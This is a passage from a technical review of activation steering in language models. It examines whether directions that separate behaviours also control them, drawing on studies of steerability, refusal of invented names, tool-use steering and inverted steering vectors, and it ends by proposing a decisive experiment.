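A single draw of three examples could also favour any method by luck, so the test should repeat each sample size many times and report the worst results as well as the average. Comparing six methods on ten behaviours, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 positive examples and 20 random draws of each size, would require 4,800 vectors. Testing each vector at eight strengths on 50 prompts would require about 1.9 million responses at one layer. That is a large number, but similar to the roughly 2.2 million responses AxBench needed to compare its eight kinds of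 direction.

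## Whether a direction that separates behaviours also controls them

Measuring how well a direction separates two classes requires only labelled activations, while measuring control requires many steered responses and often inputs on which the model shows the behaviour. If separability predicted control, a developer could choose between directions without steering the model. Studies that compare many behaviours mostly find that separability does predict control, but studies that compare several directions for one behaviour have found some that separate the classes almost perfectly yet steer the model weakly or even the wrong way.

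### Behaviours that separate well are easier to steer

Braun and colleagues looked for properties of the training activations that would explain why steering works on some datasets but not others. For each of their 36 multiple-choice datasets, they computed the mean difference from 250 pairs and used it to steer Llama 2 7B Chat on 500 other questions. Higher directional agreement (the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector) and higher d-prime along the mean difference each predicted a larger average effect and fewer backfiring inputs.

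In the most steerable datasets, the activations clustered tightly around their class means and the two classes did not overlap along the steering vector. In the least steerable ones, the classes overlapped heavily, and the activation differences for some pairs were almost perpendicular to the vector.

Braun's thesis, published online in February 2026, reports that both relationships are statistically significant. To check whether the result depends on measuring separation along the mean difference, Braun also projected the activations onto the discriminant direction and a logistic regression direction, and reports that separation along those directions supports the same conclusion. This suggests that separability is a property of the contrast set as a whole, and that some behaviours give cleaner data than others. The check does not show that the discriminant steers well, because the steering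 vector was still the mean difference.

Braun measured d-prime on the same pairs that produced the vector, which is reasonable with 250 pairs but not with three. Suppose two classes do not differ, and their activations vary equally in q directions. The difference between the sample means is only noise, yet the samples separate along it with a d-prime of about √(2q/n) for n independent examples per class. With q = 50, this is 0.6 for 250 examples and 5.8 for three. A developer with three cases of misconduct would therefore need more cases to measure separability, just as they would to measure control.

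*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends the comparison to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and to 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. Each observation is one dataset at one layer. The table gives each measure's Pearson correlation with steerability.

| Measure | Range across the six models | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
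|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47–0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the paired differences | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The signal-to-noise ratio uses the variance in every direction, whereas d-prime uses only the variance along the direction itself. Controlling for dataset removes each dataset's average and so compares layers within the same dataset. Controlling for layer compares datasets at the same depth. The rank correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.72 when controlling for layer but 0.56 when controlling for dataset, so the ratio ranks datasets more reliably than layers.

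Vector length may explain part of the correlation between steerability and the signal-to-noise ratio. As noted earlier, longer mean differences tend to get higher steerability scores, and their squared length is the numerator of the ratio. The two measures would therefore correlate somewhat even if every direction worked equally well per unit of length. On the personality datasets, the full ratio predicted steerability better than its numerator alone in all but one of the models, so length is probably not the whole explanation. Steering with vectors of equal length would be a cleaner test.

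The correlations are also less precise than they would be if all the observations were independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the effective sample size for comparing behaviours is closer to 38 than to 38 times the number of layers.

### Separability as a measure of estimation error

The same paper investigates why separability predicts steering by building artificial activations from known feature directions, one of which is the true behavioural direction. Over 6,000 runs, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one. Its correlation with the number of other active features was −0.33, and with the overlap between features −0.01. The paper argues that separability predicts steering because it reflects how well the mean difference has recovered the true direction.

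Sampling error alone would produce this result. By the earlier formula, the accuracy of a mean difference from a fixed number of pairs depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio. With the experiment's 400 pairs, ratios of 0.001 and 0.005 give cosines of 0.53 and 0.82. Sampling error matters most when examples are few. It could explain why noisy contrast sets steer badly, but not why two accurately estimated directions would steer differently. The experiment also does not test control, because its artificial activations do not feed into later layers.

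Bas and Novak reached the opposite conclusion about real behaviours. Across their 50 behaviours, measures of separation did not predict which ones would steer well. This may be partly because of how they measured separation, since having fewer examples could by itself increase the raw difference between classes. It may also be because they steered whole responses. The two studies that found a relationship used short, fixed answers in both the contrast sets and the steering tests, so control did not have to generalise as far.

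### Invented names and refusals

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. The model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly on held-out examples (AUROC 1.000). The difference of means also separated them perfectly. The researchers hoped that adding this difference would make the model refuse more often, but it made the model refuse less often.

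The model's output weights include a row for each token, which determines how strongly an activation favours that token. A refusal direction was computed by averaging the rows for words such as "cannot" and subtracting the average for words such as "Yes". It was almost perpendicular to the mean difference, with a cosine of −0.06, and it detected invented names with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

Galeone and colleagues found that this angle does not predict which behaviours one can steer. Steering worked for output format. When asked for data in JSON, the model always wrapped it in code-block markers. A direction built from the output weights for the two possible opening tokens distinguished wrapped from clean output, and adding it removed the markers on every test query. None of 100 random directions did so. But the difference between the mean activations for wrapped and clean output was nearly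 perpendicular to this direction too. Format seemed to be a perfect match only because the same vector was used for both detection and steering.

The experiment on invented names shows that accurate detection is not enough for control, but it is not a direct counterexample to Braun's finding. The classes in Braun's contrast sets differ in the answer, which is the behaviour itself, whereas the classes in this experiment differ in the question. The model made up answers to most of the questions in the positive class. The mean difference therefore represents something like "this name is unfamiliar", and the model often answers questions about unfamiliar names anyway. A closer test would use only invented names and compare the questions the model refused with those it answered.

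Galeone and colleagues also built a second detection direction from the output weights, using cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", and turned it 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% on 30 obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% on 30 less obvious fabrications, while only one of 55 real questions was affected. However, in a preliminary search with 20 invented names, refusal rates were between 80% and 90% at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees, so there is little evidence that the angle matters or that combining the two directions works better than using either alone.

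### Five directions for one decision

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) compares several directions for the same behaviour. The researchers wanted models to stop running code on problems they could solve without it. The models wrote their answers under headings such as "Reasoning" and "Code", so they chose a tool by choosing the next heading. The researchers subtracted the average activation at code headings from the average at reasoning headings, and added the result whenever the model began a heading.

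One experiment compared five directions in Llama 3.1 70B. Each was scaled to the same length, added at layer 45, and tested on 200 held-out maths problems. The whitened direction is the mean difference, corrected separately for each coordinate's variance. The shuffled direction is a probe trained on randomly reassigned labels.

| Direction | AUROC | Tool calls per problem | Accuracy on the problems |
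|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.945 | 0.235 | 69.5% |
| Whitened difference of means | 0.961 | 0.405 | 69.0% |
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 | 69.5% |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 | 74.0% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 | 73.5% |

Among the directions based on the real labels, the ranking for control is the reverse of the ranking for detection. The probe separated the headings perfectly but left more than five times as many tool calls as the mean difference did. This is expected if the probe is a filter and the mean difference is a pattern, as in the earlier discussion of discriminant analysis.

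Separability still distinguished the three informative directions from the two control directions. Across all five, the correlation between AUROC and tool calls was −0.78, about as strong as the correlations across datasets. Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that separability can correlate strongly with control over behaviour even when the direction with the highest AUROC is a poor choice.

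The comparison has no unsteered baseline. In the paper's main experiment, the same model made 3.53 calls per problem without steering and 0.82 with the mean difference. The 0.82 does not match the 0.235 in the table, so the 3.53 baseline may not apply here. It is therefore unclear how much of the reduction any vector of that length would have produced. The comparison also covers only one random direction and one model.

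Other results support the claim that the models use the mean difference. Adding it to the activations reduced tool calls in 14 of the 15 combinations of five models and three kinds of task. Removing the activations' component along that direction increased tool calls in all 15. The researchers did not run the removal test on the probe direction, so nobody knows whether the model relies on it.

### Directions that work in reverse

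A weak steering effect may simply mean that later layers make little use of a direction, but Torop and colleagues found directions with a strong and consistent effect of the wrong sign, which they call inverted steering vectors. They looked at single attention heads. An attention module runs many heads in parallel and adds up their outputs, and each head's output has its own mean difference between positive and negative examples.

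For a head's mean difference to count as an inverted steering vector, it has to meet three conditions:

1. It separates the classes well, with positive examples scoring higher. The cut-off was an AUROC of 0.85, or 0.80 for truthfulness.
2. The behaviour score falls as the steering strength α rises. The rank correlation had to be −0.5 or lower.
3. It has a large inverted effect, defined as the highest mean score at any α ≤ 0 minus the lowest mean score at any α ≥ 0.

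The search covered five behaviours in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. For each of the 15 combinations, Torop and colleagues selected the three heads with the largest inverted effects and the three with the largest normal effects, then measured all 90 again on new questions. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, yet the score fell with every increase in α, with an inverted effect of 0.5. Such vectors exist in all three models, but the search does not show how common they are because it selected the most extreme heads.

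Finding them by steering each head and rating the text would be expensive. Torop and colleagues devised a test that needs no generated text:

1. Add α times the head's mean difference to its output while the model reads a question.
2. At the last token of the question, look at every later head that separates the classes well. Measure how much the projection on that head's own mean difference has changed.
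3. Divide the average change by the standard deviation of that projection across unsteered questions.
4. Repeat for several values of α and compute the slope.
5. Average the slopes over the later heads.

A positive result means that steering makes the later heads look as they do when the behaviour is present, and a negative result means that they look as they do when it is absent, even though the steered head has moved towards the positive class. The sign of the average correctly classified 81% of the 90 vectors. The AUROC was 0.91 for all 90 and 0.99 for the 36 with the strongest and most consistent effects. Accuracy could be lower on ordinary heads, whose effects are weaker.

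The test is also fast, taking two to four seconds for one behaviour and one steering strength, compared with one and a half to three minutes to generate the steered responses. However, it needs labelled examples to find the later heads and their directions. The training sets in this study contained 52 to 150 questions, so the test's reliability with a handful of examples is unknown.

Torop and colleagues used the test to improve inference-time intervention, a 2023 method that steers the attention heads that best separate the behaviours, all with the same sign. They reversed the sign for every head with a negative result and repeated the search for the best number of heads and strength. This improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen. Noise could explain the smallest gains but probably not the larger ones.

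Ordinary steering had the wrong effect on truthfulness in Gemma. The unsteered model scored 0.71. Steering towards truthfulness left the score unchanged, and steering away from it raised the score to 0.75. After the sign changes, steering towards truthfulness raised the score to 0.82, and steering away lowered it to 0.65.

### Why separation and control come apart

The simplest explanation is that the model has formed a representation that later layers do not use. Galeone and colleagues found signs of this at layer 25, near the end of Gemma. When they removed the component of the activations along their output-weight detection direction, the model's preference for repeating the start of the invented name barely changed.

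Inverted vectors need a further explanation, because the model does respond to them. The running example suggests one, if its two coordinates are the outputs of two heads and later layers respond to the discriminant, (−1, 5). The positive examples average 3 higher on the first coordinate, which separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.94. But the discriminant gives this coordinate a negative weight to correct for shared variation, so increasing the first head's output would reduce the response.

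| Steering applied | Change in activation | Change in response |
|---|---|---|
| First head only | (3, 0) | −3 |
| Both heads | (3, 4) | 17 |
| Both heads, with the first reversed | (−3, 4) | 23 |

Steering the first head alone has the opposite of the intended effect, though steering both heads works as intended. The worst-case guarantee for the mean difference does not rule this out, because it applies to the whole activation, not to parts of it. Reversing the first head's direction increases the effect, as the sign changes did in most of the experiments. Torop and colleagues regard their test as a diagnosis and do not claim to have found the mechanism.

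Confounds are another cause, because anything that differs between the classes can raise separability, whether or not it affects the behaviour. The tokens closest to Galeone and colleagues' mean difference were a mixture that seemed to reflect the structure of the prompts. A confound can be especially misleading because it makes a poor contrast set look clean. For example, topic is easy to detect, but a skewed choice of topics badly weakened steering in the planted-topic test.

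Curvature can also break the link. Near α = 0, one can approximate the behaviour score by

score(α) ≈ score(0) + bα + cα²

Here b is the effect of a very small step, and c describes how sharply the response bends. Separability determines neither number. If c is large and negative, steering in either direction soon lowers the score. Panickssery and colleagues' three sycophancy scores, at multipliers of −1, 0 and 1, seem to fit this pattern, with b = 0.02 and c = −0.05. That curve peaks at a multiplier of 0.2. A curve of this form fits any three points, so confirming the shape would require testing more multipliers.

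Curvature does not explain the clearest inverted vectors. If b were 0, steps of α and −α would have the same effect. But the wealth-seeking vector had opposite effects at positive and negative strengths, so b must be negative.

The activations may also lie along a curve, as they seem to for the days of the week. A straight step between two class means can then produce an activation unlike any natural one, and the best direction differs between inputs. In a thesis, Braun favours this kind of explanation, arguing that one constant vector is too simple to represent many behaviours. Low directional agreement is consistent with that, but noise and confounds that vary between pairs would also produce it.

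### Why the studies reach different answers

Differences in what each study varied explain much of the disagreement. Braun and colleagues applied one method to many behaviours, so their datasets ranged from heavy overlap to complete separation. Across that range, low separability suggests that the contrast set is noisy or incoherent. Chen and colleagues compared different directions for the same behaviour, and all three of their informative directions had an AUROC above 0.94. At that level, further gains in AUROC mostly reflect better noise suppression, which helps detection but does not necessarily help steering.

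It also matters whether a method steers a whole layer or a single head. Braun and *Signatures of Steerability* steered the residual stream, where a mean difference moves all the features that usually change together. Steering one head moves only part of that combination. Inverted vectors therefore cast more doubt on methods that select heads by their AUROC than on the ordinary mean difference. Steering a whole layer can still produce the wrong sign, as Galeone and colleagues found when they steered the residual stream.

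Bas and Novak's result is harder to reconcile, because they also compared behaviours and steered with vectors from a whole layer. The results may differ because the studies measured separation and tested control differently, but nobody has tested this explanation on the same data.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would vary both the behaviour and the direction. For each of about 40 behaviours, researchers could compute six directions from the same examples: the mean difference, the discriminant, two mixtures of these, a logistic regression probe and a probe trained on shuffled labels. The mixtures would also show how well Sadeghi and Becker's result, which came from only three models, generalises.

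The researchers would measure separability on examples not used to compute the directions. They would then scale the directions to disrupt unrelated text equally, and steer with them at several positive and negative strengths. With eight strengths and 100 prompts, this requires 192,000 responses for one model and one sample size. The key comparison is between how well separability correlates with steering effect across behaviours for the same method, and how well it does so across methods for the same behaviour. If only the correlation across behaviours is high, separability can help a developer judge a contrast set but not choose a direction.

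The same experiment could test the proposed causes. Very small steps would measure b, which shows whether the later layers respond in the intended direction, and larger steps would reveal curvature. The contrast set could include responses with and without the behaviour for each prompt, which would limit confounds by keeping the input the same in both classes. Repeating the experiment with 3, 10, 30 and 100 examples would test the role of sampling error. If separability predicts steering mainly because it tracks that error, the correlation across behaviours should weaken as the vectors become more accurate.
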